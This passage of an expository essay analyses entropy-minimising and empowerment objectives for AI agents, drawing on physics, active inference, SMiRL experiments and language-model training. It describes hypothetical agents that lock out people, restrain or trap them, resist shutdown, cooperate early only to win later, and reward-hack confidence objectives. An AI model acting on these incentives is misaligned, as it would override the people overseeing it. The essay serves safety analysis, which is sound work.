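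An agent rewarded for reducing entropy can keep gaining from better sensors indefinitely. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures an object's position to within a certain width and then shifts the object towards a target. If a bucket could be anywhere along an 8-metre shelf, a sensor accurate to 1 metre allows an entropy reduction of 3 bits, while one accurate to 1 millimetre allows about 13. Each halving of the width allows another bit, and because position is continuous, the score has no maximum.

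An entropy-minimising agent has to control the world, either by learning about it and responding, or by forcing it into the same state whatever it was before. The theorem does not prove that the agent needs sensors, because the second method can work without them. A press that stamps a head on whichever face of the coin is up would remove the coin's entropy without detecting which face that was, and an agent with a large enough freezer may not have to observe what it is freezing.

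Other people interfere with either method. Touchette and Lloyd show that the uncertainty left after the best possible control comes from outside influences, which they treat as noise. If a visitor later has a one in ten chance of turning the coin over, that adds back 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The controller therefore has an incentive to lock the door, and to stay switched on so that it can correct later disturbances. The theorems about power by Turner and colleagues apply only to most objectives, but here the incentive follows directly from the formula, and $\Delta H$ includes no penalty for acting on it.

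### Stars

How far this goes depends on how much entropy there is to prevent. Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* with suns lighting and heating empty rooms while the universe's negentropy, its stock of usable order, is lost. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster has about $10^{13}$ stars. A planet-sized computer could use one star's output to perform about $10^{42}$ operations a second, compared with roughly $10^{17}$ for a human brain. On those figures, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about $10^{38}$ potential human lives.

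Bostrom values negentropy for the lives it could support. An agent that minimises entropy for its own sake would have no reason to spend negentropy on supporting lives, but it would have reasons to control the stars. The Sun's light carries away roughly $9 \times 10^{22}$ joules per kelvin of entropy every second, about as much as eight billion resting people would produce in a million years. If the boundary includes the whole universe, the agent gains by putting stars out whenever this prevents more entropy than it creates. If the boundary is local, stars are the best available power supply for the agent's freezers.

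Bostrom argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. An entropy-minimising agent that doesn't discount the future could reason in the same way. It would lose very little by cooperating for its first few decades if that made its eventual success more likely.

### Any goal can take this form

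A designer could try to repair the objective by telling the agent which orderly states to aim for. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows that minimising the world's expected description length under a model that encodes those preferences is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

Wentworth starts from efficient codes, which give short descriptions to likely states and long ones to unlikely states. A state $x$ with probability $M(x)$ under a model $M$ takes $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits to describe. Wentworth chooses an $M$ that describes how the world ought to look, where normally it would be someone's best guess about the world, and has the agent change the world until its description is short. If $M$ assigns a high probability to there being a house on the site, a pile of timber takes many bits to describe and a finished house takes few, so the agent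 builds the house.

Any goal can supply the model. Take a utility function $u$, which gives every state a number, and set

$$M(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (In a world with finitely many states, such a $Z$ always exists.) The description length of a state is then $\log_2 Z - \alpha u(x)$. Since $Z$ and $\alpha$ are constants, minimising the expected length is the same thing as maximising expected utility.

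If $P$ is the actual distribution of outcomes, the expected length splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log_2 M(x)] = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,M)$$

These are the entropy of the outcome and its relative entropy with respect to the model. In the broom example, suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 and an empty one 0, with $\alpha = 3$. The model then assigns probability 8/9 to a full cauldron.

| Chance of a full cauldron | Entropy (bits) | Departure from the model (bits) | Total (bits) |
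|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 8/9 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The broom scores better by making a full cauldron certain than by matching the model exactly, so it has the same reason as the original broom to carry one more bucket.

Wentworth offers the equivalence as a way of understanding agents and does not claim that it makes them safe. It means that we can infer almost nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that its objective is called "entropy minimisation". The formula fits a paperclip maximiser as well as it fits a benevolent machine. The two differ only in $M$, so $M$ would have to contain any information about what people value that Marklund and colleagues' theorem requires. The plain entropy objective omits $M$ and therefore omits that information.

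### Rewarding depth instead of order

In *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, Benthall tries to supply the information in bulk and also uses a different quantity, the physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth. This is roughly the time that a program with no wasted length needs to produce a given description. A crystal is shallow because a short program can print its repeating pattern quickly. Random noise is also shallow because the program can only contain the noise and copy it out. A living organism is deep if a program can produce it only by working through something like its evolution. An objective based on depth therefore does not favour frozen matter.

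Benthall's objective is to maximise

$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h)$$

Here $D$ is logical depth (not relative entropy), $u$ describes the universe and $h$ describes humanity at the moment the agent starts. Benthall would put everything that might matter into $h$, including DNA, the structure of brains, culture and perhaps all of recorded history. $D(u/h)$ is the depth of the universe for a program that receives $h$ as input.

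Benthall compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life carries on, and in the other, crystal formations cover the Earth and produce self-replicating machines, and nothing human survives. Suppose both have a depth of 1,000 and the history leading up to $h$ accounts for 400. Given $h$, a program needs only another 600 to reach the human future, so $g$ is 400. It still needs the full 1,000 to reach the crystal future, so $g$ is zero there. Benthall claims only that the objective would keep humanity in existence. Since nobody can compute $g$ exactly, he hopes that a computable approximation will follow.

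The most damaging objection came from a reader of the post. An agent could take $h$, scramble it repeatedly with a hash function (a procedure that turns any text into a meaningless string), and fill the universe with the output. In the example, 600 units of scrambling on top of $h$ give a total depth of 1,000 and a depth of 600 given $h$, so the result scores 400, the same as the human future. Benthall replied that hashing once and copying the result would leave the universe with limited depth, and doubted the comparison because logical depth depends on the fastest of all possible programs. Someone answered in another comment that the agent could keep hashing. If computing times add up as they do in this example, Benthall's objective cannot distinguish human history from a long and pointless calculation that begins with it.

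Other readers doubted that depth contributed much. One feared that some microscopic property like temperature would dominate the score, as it does with physical entropy. Benthall answered that $h$ contains the large-scale features and would pick them out. Another reader objected that the proposal then relied almost entirely on $h$, and that a designer who has $h$ could just tell the agent to preserve it. Benthall argues that it is easier to record everything that might matter than to define what is essential about humanity and what would count as its survival. That is an advantage over plain entropy, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to gain control, because $g$ scores the state of the whole universe without penalising how the agent brings it about. The second reader also pictured people drugged in pods and fed a stream of carefully selected information, which might keep $D(u/h)$ low very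 efficiently.

### An environment with no objective

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes to give the agents no objective at all and to design the physics of the simulated world they live in. The framework, RECLAIM, starts with a population of tiny neural networks on a grid. Streams of data flow across the grid, and each network, or unit, has an energy budget:

$$E(t+1) = E(t) + \alpha\, C(t)\,V(t) - \beta K(t) - \gamma$$

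The unit gains energy according to the volume of data it processes, $V$, and how well it compresses that data, $C$. It pays for its computation, $K$, and a fixed cost of existing, $\gamma$. A unit with no energy left disappears, and one with a large surplus makes a mutated copy of itself. The compression term is

$$C = \frac{V_{\text{in}}}{V_{\text{repr}}}\; e^{-\text{Error}}$$

where $V_{\text{in}}$ is the size of the input, $V_{\text{repr}}$ is the number of active nodes and the error measures how badly the unit predicted its next input. A unit that handles 100 inputs with 10 active nodes and an error of 0.1 has a $C$ of about 9. So the thermodynamics here is an invented economy in which prediction earns energy, and it is separate from the physical entropy of the computer.

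Zare's case for safety is that the equation doesn't refer to anything humans want. Reward hacking exploits a gap between a score and the intention behind it, and Zare argues that no such gap can exist without an intention. Zare accepts that the equation selects which units survive, as a fitness function does in ordinary evolutionary computing, but compares it to gravity rather than to a teacher marking an exam.

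The comparison with gravity is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which closes several loopholes in the equation. A unit might pass its input straight through, shrink to a single node to inflate the compression ratio, or memorise a short repeating pattern. Zare counters these with running costs, a limit on the constants, and data streams that drift over time, whereas gravity needs no such fixes. Zare also has an intended result, the evolution of real intelligence, and acknowledges that the equation may select for minimal survival strategies instead.

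Another possible loophole is that two adjacent units might both earn plenty of energy by sending each other very simple signals, while learning nothing about the data. This might work because units can also earn energy by compressing their neighbours' outputs, and the neighbours lose none.

As for power-seeking, RECLAIM selects directly for two of the tendencies on Bostrom's list, survival and gathering resources. Zare hopes that a well-designed environment will make harmful behaviour use too much energy to last, but no term in the equation penalises harm to people. The designer also gives up direct control over what the units become. Zare does not guarantee safety, and leaves open whether complex units would develop goals of their own. RECLAIM is still a theory. The planned first experiment would put identical units on a small grid with four data streams, one of them pure noise, and check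 whether the population learns to avoid the noise.

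## Minimising the agent's own uncertainty

An objective can also refer to the entropy of what an agent sees or believes. This is appealing in practice because the broom has no instrument to measure the workshop's disorder, but it can calculate the uncertainty in its own model of the workshop.

"Uncertainty" can mean several things here, each leading to different behaviour. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Information is Power* with an agent in a field where the weather changes and a goat wanders in and out of view.

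- If the agent minimises the entropy of its next observation, it goes where little changes and avoids the goat.
- If it minimises the entropy of its belief about the world, it finds the goat and keeps track of it.
- If it minimises the entropy of the states it visits over time, it finds the goat and builds a fence around it.

To define these exactly, let $q_t(z)$ be the probability that the agent gives at step $t$ to the world being in state $z$. The belief objective minimises $H(q_t)$. The visitation objective first averages the agent's beliefs over an episode of $T$ steps and then minimises the entropy of the average:

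$$\bar q(z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} q_t(z), \qquad \text{minimise } H(\bar q)$$

Suppose a mouse in the workshop jumps to a random corner at every step. The broom can face the wall, watch all four corners, or cage the mouse and look at the cage.

| | Next observation (bits) | Belief (bits) | States over time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the wall | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Watch the mouse | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cage the mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

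Once the mouse is in the cage, the broom has the best possible score on all three objectives, but only the visitation objective requires a cage. A broom scored on its observations does just as well by facing the wall, and one scored on its beliefs does just as well by watching. An identity from information theory shows why the visitation objective is more demanding:

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t D(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$$

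The first sum is the agent's average uncertainty, and the second is how much its belief changes during the episode. Facing the wall leaves 2 bits in the first sum, and watching the mouse leaves 2 bits in the second. To remove both, the broom has to know where the mouse is and keep it there.

### The dark-room problem

The trouble with minimising surprising observations came up in neuroscience before anyone built such agents. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the creature's model of the world gives to the observation $o$. It is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses an upper bound called free energy, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* writes as

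$$F = D\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

Here $s$ is the hidden cause of the observation and $q(s)$ is the creature's belief about it. Relative entropy is never negative, so $F$ is never less than the surprise. The creature can lower $F$ by improving its beliefs, which shrinks the first term, or by acting to get observations that are likely under its model, which shrinks the second. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both work by lowering $F$.

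The dark-room problem is that an animal that acted only to reduce surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes that because animals show no interest in such rooms, perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and most creatures don't expect to live in dark rooms. A year later, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* put the point formally. It distinguishes the entropy of a creature's states, $H[S]$, from their long-run surprise given a particular model $m$, $H[S \mid m]$. Only the second matters in the theory.

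For example, suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 5% and divides the other 95% equally among four daylight scenes. A permanently dark room has zero entropy, but each look at it carries about 4.3 bits of surprise. A daylit place that switches at random among the four scenes has 2 bits of entropy but about 2.1 bits of surprise per look. So the animal is less surprised in daylight, even though daylight is less predictable.

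Friston has also given a different answer, in an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, saying that people who enter a dark room turn on the light because this resolves their uncertainty. This is the belief objective, and it gets the agent out of the dark room if there is something outside or in the shadows that the agent knows it doesn't know. It also gives the agent a lasting reason to acquire better sensors, as the Touchette-Lloyd bound did for an agent trying to reduce the entropy of the world.

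### The goal moves into the prior

The reply about expectations works as a defence of a theory about animals. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* calls the dark-room complaint easy to dismiss because an agent's model "may or may not specify darkened rooms as characteristic". But someone designing an agent has to decide what its model specifies, which is the hard part.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a human doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room but a bat might. Both follow the same principle, and their behaviour differs only because their prior expectations do. Evolution gives animals priors such as an aversion to dehydration. An AI didn't evolve, so its designers or its training data have to supply its priors. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a similar objection in a 2013 blog post, arguing that without an independent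 source of goals the account makes little sense and the dark-room problem returns. *The Problems with Prediction* likewise lists, among the concerns behind the problem, whether anyone can specify an environment for the organism to seek that isn't the dark room.

Even on this reply, then, minimising surprise is not a goal until someone specifies the prior. Wentworth's equivalence, from the discussion of the world's entropy, applies here because expected surprise under a model equals expected description length. A designer can therefore turn any utility function, including a bad one, into a prior.

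An agent still has an incentive to gain control when its goal is encoded in its prior. A broom whose prior gives a full cauldron high probability has the same reasons as before to carry an extra bucket and to keep anyone from stopping it.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, goes further and treats the standard instrumental goals as parts of active inference. Kapelko defines an agent as a system that minimises

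$$A = \alpha L_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

The curiosity term concerns errors in the agent's predictions, and the empowerment term concerns how much its actions can influence its future. The last term covers any other goals the agent has picked up during training. Kapelko then assigns each goal in a list of instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference count as empowerment, while self-preservation counts as both.

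If this is right, an active-inference agent doesn't need any further goal to make resources useful, because the objective already rewards the control they bring. But the argument for it is a table of labels without a derivation for each entry, and Kapelko acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". The sign is also a problem, because minimising the sum as written would reduce empowerment unless $\beta$ is negative.

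The "convergence" in Kapelko's title mostly refers to how quickly training finds agent-like objectives. Kapelko estimates that these are a vanishingly small share of all possible objectives, but argues that training reaches them unusually fast because $A$ is smooth and convex. Kapelko argues for smoothness but assumes convexity, so the conclusion that agents are likely to emerge by themselves in large models is a conjecture.

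### Playing Tetris to avoid surprises

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents whose only reward was to avoid surprise. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. The agent then adds the new state to its record and refits the model. With logarithms to base 2, a state that the model gives a probability of one half scores −1, and one that it gives a probability of 1% scores −6.6. The agent gains by finding a situation it can stay in, because each step spent there makes the situation more familiar.

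In a static world, this objective would lead an agent to do nothing, so Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that get messier unless someone acts. In Tetris, the blocks keep falling and an idle player's board fills up. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent rewarded directly for staying alive. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. Agents rewarded for seeking novelty did badly in the same tests. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks, and the humanoids jumped off the cliff.

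Berseth and colleagues also measured how well each environment suits SMiRL. They compared the entropy reached by a novelty-seeking agent and by a SMiRL agent with that of an agent acting at random, then added the two differences. A negative total means that the environment is disordered by default and takes effort to make orderly. The total was −43.4 for one of the Doom games and −10.4 for Tetris, but +14.3 for the Atari game *Berzerk*. They expected SMiRL to perform poorly on most Atari games. The good results therefore come from environments where staying alive and keeping things predictable happen to require the same actions.

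One of the smaller experiments by Berseth and colleagues supports the point about priors. They started the agent's model with pictures of Tetris boards that a user wanted to see, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. The learning rule was unchanged, but the pictures had become the goal. They also observe that the choice of what the agent senses strongly influences what it does. They suggest that surprise minimisation might reduce the harm from badly written rewards by discouraging unusual behaviour, but they did not test this. It would help only where the harmful behaviour is unfamiliar to the agent, so it would not discourage harm that the agent has been causing long enough to expect.

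### Two rooms

In most of these tests, the SMiRL agent sees all of its world, so it can't avoid a surprise by looking away. Rhinehart and colleagues tested it in settings where it can.

Their main test is a grid with two rooms. The left room is empty, and the right one contains coloured particles that bounce off the walls. The agent can move, wait, or "tag" a particle, which stops it permanently. The smaller version is a 5-by-5 grid with two particles, and the agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch around itself. The larger version is a 15-by-15 grid with five particles and a 5-by-5 view. Each episode lasts 100 steps. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps, repeated the training from three random starting points, and ran 50 test episodes for each.

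No agent received a reward for tagging. The SMiRL agent, scored on its observations, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. An agent rewarded for gaining information about the state of the world found the particles and watched them without interfering. Rhinehart and colleagues' agent, designed to reduce the entropy of visited states, sought out the particles and stopped them.

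The same pattern appeared in two three-dimensional worlds. In a Doom arena where monsters close in from all sides, the information-seeking agent turned until a monster was near and then kept it in the centre of its view, because a nearby monster keeps producing unpredictable events. The visitation agent rotated and shot the monsters. Another variant shot the monsters visible at the start and then turned back and forth over the area it had cleared, in effect making its own dark room.

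In a room with a bouncing box, the visitation agent usually froze the box. An agent with an added reward for information pinned the box against the wall but left it rattling back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this agent let the box keep moving because the movement gave the agent more to learn.

There is a complication in the formula for the most successful agent. Its reward is

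$$r_t = -D(q_t\,\|\,\bar q)$$

which is only the second part of the identity for visitation entropy. It penalises a belief that moves around but not one that is vague. In the mouse example, a broom that faces the wall and never has any idea where the mouse is would get the maximum score of zero, the same as one that cages it. Rhinehart and colleagues left out the other part to encourage exploration, and their agent did go after the particles, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee it. A reward that kept both parts and added a bonus for information controlled the objects about as well overall.

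The agent gains control by tagging objects, even though it receives no task reward. Its objective doesn't refer to particles, monsters or boxes. It stops them because it can remain sure about a stationary object without going back to look. In Bostrom's argument, an agent seeks control because it helps with some further goal, but this agent has no further goal. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent of this kind might trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more. Several such robots would probably try to trap or disable each other.

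Whether the agent would avoid or seek shutdown depends on how the designer scales the reward and scores shutdown. The reward above is never more than zero, so most steps lower the agent's total reward. If shutdown ends the scoring, the agent loses nothing by being off and may even prefer it. If the designer adds a seemingly harmless constant to make the rewards positive, the agent gains by staying on for as long as possible.

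There has been little later work on these agents, and nobody appears to have replicated the two-room result. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) gave the SMiRL reward a more modest role, adding it to an ordinary reward that defined the task in a simulation of energy pricing. Energy use was steadier with a weight of about 0.12 on the surprise term than without the term.

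### Language models rewarded for confidence

The idea has had a much larger second life in the training of language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The entropy of that distribution measures how undecided it is. Engineers usually train models on maths by rewarding correct answers, which requires somebody to know the answers. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, removed the answers and rewarded the model only for low entropy:

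$$r(y) = -\sum_{t} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's written solution and $\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})$ is its distribution over the next token, given what it has written so far. This objective is the reverse of the entropy bonus that engineers use to encourage exploration.

It worked surprisingly well on one family of models. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on five sets of maths problems. The last column shows scores for RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method that checks the model's final answers.

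| Model | Before training | Entropy reward only | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6 | 19.9 | 25.6 |

On coding problems, the entropy reward raised the average score from 22.3 to 27.0, compared with 27.5 using checked answers. Agarwal and colleagues also tried lowering entropy while the model writes, without any training. On the main problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, with background knowledge supplied in the prompt, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 4.6% to 10.7%, above GPT-4o's 9.2%. They had to stop reducing entropy at a set floor, because otherwise the model would pick its top choice every time.

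Their explanation is that a capable model tends to be right when it is confident, so making it more confident brings out abilities it already has. The Llama result fits this, since the same training barely improved a model that was weaker at maths reasoning to begin with.

Other results suggest that part of the gain has little to do with uncertainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found improvements across several model families, but notes that the Qwen maths models often start at or near zero because they struggle to follow instructions, which leaves them a lot of room to improve. Wang's blog post *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier result in which training a smaller Qwen model to *raise* its entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved its score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, by about 25%. If raising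 and lowering entropy both help, some of the benefit must come from something other than reduced uncertainty.

### When confidence turns into confident error

Agarwal and colleagues stopped each training run early, based on the model's performance on a separate validation set. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, kept going. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind does without correct answers.)

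He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using several rewards that depend only on the model's own output. One of these is majority voting, where the model answers a problem several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches its most common one. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority voting at first matched training on the correct answers, and sometimes beat it. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. also tuned four training settings for five different rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came at around 1,000 training steps, or about four passes through the problems.

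The mathematics of majority voting explains why. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training went all the way to the best policy for the current reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a relative-entropy penalty that holds the model near its previous behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct does not enter the calculation. He and colleagues prove that, if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving it every time. They extend the analysis to the other rewards, including those based on entropy.

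They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, this time with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its existing answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

How a model fails depends on how the reward measures confidence. A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution favours short solutions, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and the model's answers became too brief. The entropy rewards averaged over all tokens, so the model could improve its score by padding its solutions with repeated text. Repetition is about the most predictable text a language model can write, so this padding resembles the dark-room problem, in which an agent minimises its uncertainty by staying where nothing changes.

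*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested the explanation by training on majority answers but leaving out the incorrect ones. This stabilised performance, so training the model on its own wrong answers does seem to be the main cause of the collapse. When the incorrect answers were included, the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply.

Small training sets were much safer. He and colleagues found no collapse over 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Even when they trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the model's majority answers were wrong, its scores on other problems improved. The model had learned nothing true about the training problems, so the improvement must have come from a general sharpening of its habits. Their measurements suggest that small sets are safe because they change the model less.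 Its relative entropy from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also traces collapse to the coupling between tasks, through which training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others.

Outside mathematics, a model's confidence is a worse guide to quality. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes how rewarding confidence pushes a model's writing towards common, formulaic phrases.

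These experiments are a clear example of specification failure, but they show less about power because the model controls only its own text. The designers wanted correct answers and used confidence as a proxy, but as training continued, higher confidence stopped corresponding to more correct answers.

He et al. had more success when the model could check its answers. In a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, they rewarded the model according to its own judgment of whether each expression worked. Around step 200, its judgments became less reliable as it began to exploit them, but their reliability then recovered, and final accuracy was well above what an entropy reward achieved. Checking an expression is easier than finding one, and the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence when it wrote the expression.

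Entropy-based training barely improved one model's predictions about people's values, however. Agarwal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct statements about a particular person and asked it to predict which new statements would also fit that person. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and 66.3% after the best of their three entropy-based training methods.

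## Maximising future options, for the agent or for people

An agent that minimises entropy or uncertainty scores well by narrowing what can happen. Other researchers instead propose rewarding an agent for keeping possibilities open. A designer who can't predict what people will want later can still have the agent preserve many choices. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether the objective counts its own choices or people's.

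### A force towards open futures

In physics, an entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that many microscopic arrangements can produce. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied this idea to futures. Starting from the present state $x(0)$, they consider every path $x(t)$ the system might take during the next $\tau$ seconds and calculate the entropy of those paths:

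$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

This is Shannon's formula applied to whole futures, with natural logarithms and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ in front. The force points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets how strong the push is.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four small mechanical worlds without giving any of them a goal. A particle in a box drifted to the centre, as far as possible from the walls that limit its paths. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and balanced it there, since from the top the cart can easily send the pole to any other angle. In the third simulation, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc stuck inside. In the last, two discs in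 separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at once and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer call the last two results tool use and social cooperation.

The worlds were built so that solving the puzzle was an obvious way to make more futures possible. The entropy covers every moving part, so freeing a disc stuck in a tube increases it a lot. In a real workshop, there are many other ways to increase it, such as breaking crockery.

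*Comment* (2013), a reply to the paper, questions whether the formula explains the results. If random kicks are equally strong everywhere and time moves in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of the kicks. That sum is the same from every starting point, so it doesn't rise in any direction and the formula gives no force. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer confine their systems to a bounded region, which makes the available paths depend on where the system starts. The boundaries may therefore cause much of the behaviour.

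### Options counted in bits

Empowerment is an older measure of options and leaves out the noise. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's actions as messages sent into its own future and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions.

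If the agent can bring about any of $k$ different outcomes with certainty, its empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. For example, a broom that can walk to any of eight corners has 3 bits of empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the outcome, so the mutual information between actions and outcome equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy can't exceed $\log_2 k$, and the agent reaches this limit by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among them with equal probability.

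With noise, the mutual information splits into two terms:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

Suppose a gale blows the broom into one of the eight corners at random, whatever the broom does. The outcome still has 3 bits of entropy, but all 3 remain once we know the action, so the broom's empowerment is zero. Causal path entropy doesn't subtract this remaining entropy, so it can give a high value to a varied future even when the agent has no influence over it.

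Empowerment is hard to calculate over long periods. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with ten possible actions has ten billion sequences of ten steps to consider.

### The means becomes the goal

In the two-door choice, going right was optimal for three quarters of randomly drawn rewards. An agent that maximises its own empowerment always goes right, because the right door leads to three end states and so gives it $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of empowerment, while the left door leads only to shutdown and gives it $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

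The designer deliberately gives this agent the final goal of maximising its own future options, which Bostrom describes as a means to other goals. People can lower the agent's score by making the results of its actions less predictable, which gives it a reason to restrain them.

Wissner-Gross draws a similar conclusion about causal entropy. In an io9 interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggests that intelligence may emerge from trying to control all possible futures, whereas in science fiction the intelligence comes first. He expects such AIs to be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". In an early version of the balancing experiment, an agent on a pogo stick found a rhythm of pushes that broke the simulation. Asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly, he says there is no universal answer yet. He notes that the agents cooperate when cooperation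 opens more futures, but that trading algorithms compete for scarce resources and have become somewhat indifferent to the human economy.

The objective also omits the task. A broom that maximises its future options has no reason to fill the cauldron unless a full cauldron gives it more options. The objective gives every outcome, including a flood, equal weight.

### An argument from living things

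*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) defends entropy maximisation as the basis of any real agreement between an AI's values and ours. Kiefer treats empowerment, causal entropic forces and free-energy minimisation as versions of one principle, maximising entropy under constraints. An agent lowers free energy by avoiding surprise, but free energy can also be written as an energy term minus an entropy term, so an agent that minimises it also keeps its beliefs as spread out as the constraints allow.

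Kiefer argues that a program that maximises a coded reward has no reason to avoid reward hacking, because only the reward drives it. In Kiefer's view, living things differ because their drives are patterns in noisy physical matter, and the noise lets them revise even deep drives. Curiosity and self-revision then come from the physics without anyone coding them in, which Kiefer thinks rules out short-sighted reward hacking in general.

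This requires unusual hardware, in which physical fluctuations themselves carry out the computation. Adding an entropy term to an ordinary program would not be enough, so the argument gives little support to the objectives above as anyone would run them today. People are also a counterexample. Kiefer discusses drug addiction and electrical stimulation of pleasure centres as human forms of reward hacking, and the noise in our brains has not prevented either.

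Kiefer's agent would not cling to its present goals or to its own survival at any cost, so it would at least lack two of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. But an agent that holds its values loosely may drop good ones as easily as bad ones. Its specific values come from the constraints, and Kiefer says little about which constraints to choose. Kiefer claims that "entropic motivation" is necessary for genuine alignment and accepts that, by this standard, plankton are already deeply aligned with human beings.

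### Penalising the agent's empowerment

If empowerment measures what people fear in an agent, a designer could subtract it from the agent's score. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. They would prefer that the robot not be in a position to pour the water there, even if it never intends to. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to allow shutdown, because an agent that is off has zero empowerment.

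Amodei and colleagues explain why penalising an agent's empowerment fails in its simple form. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only two outcomes, so it adds at most 1 bit of empowerment. Twenty ordinary light switches give it about a million combinations, or 20 bits, so the penalty would steer the agent away from the switches and towards the button. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment because every action leaves a different record, although the effect on the world may be slight.

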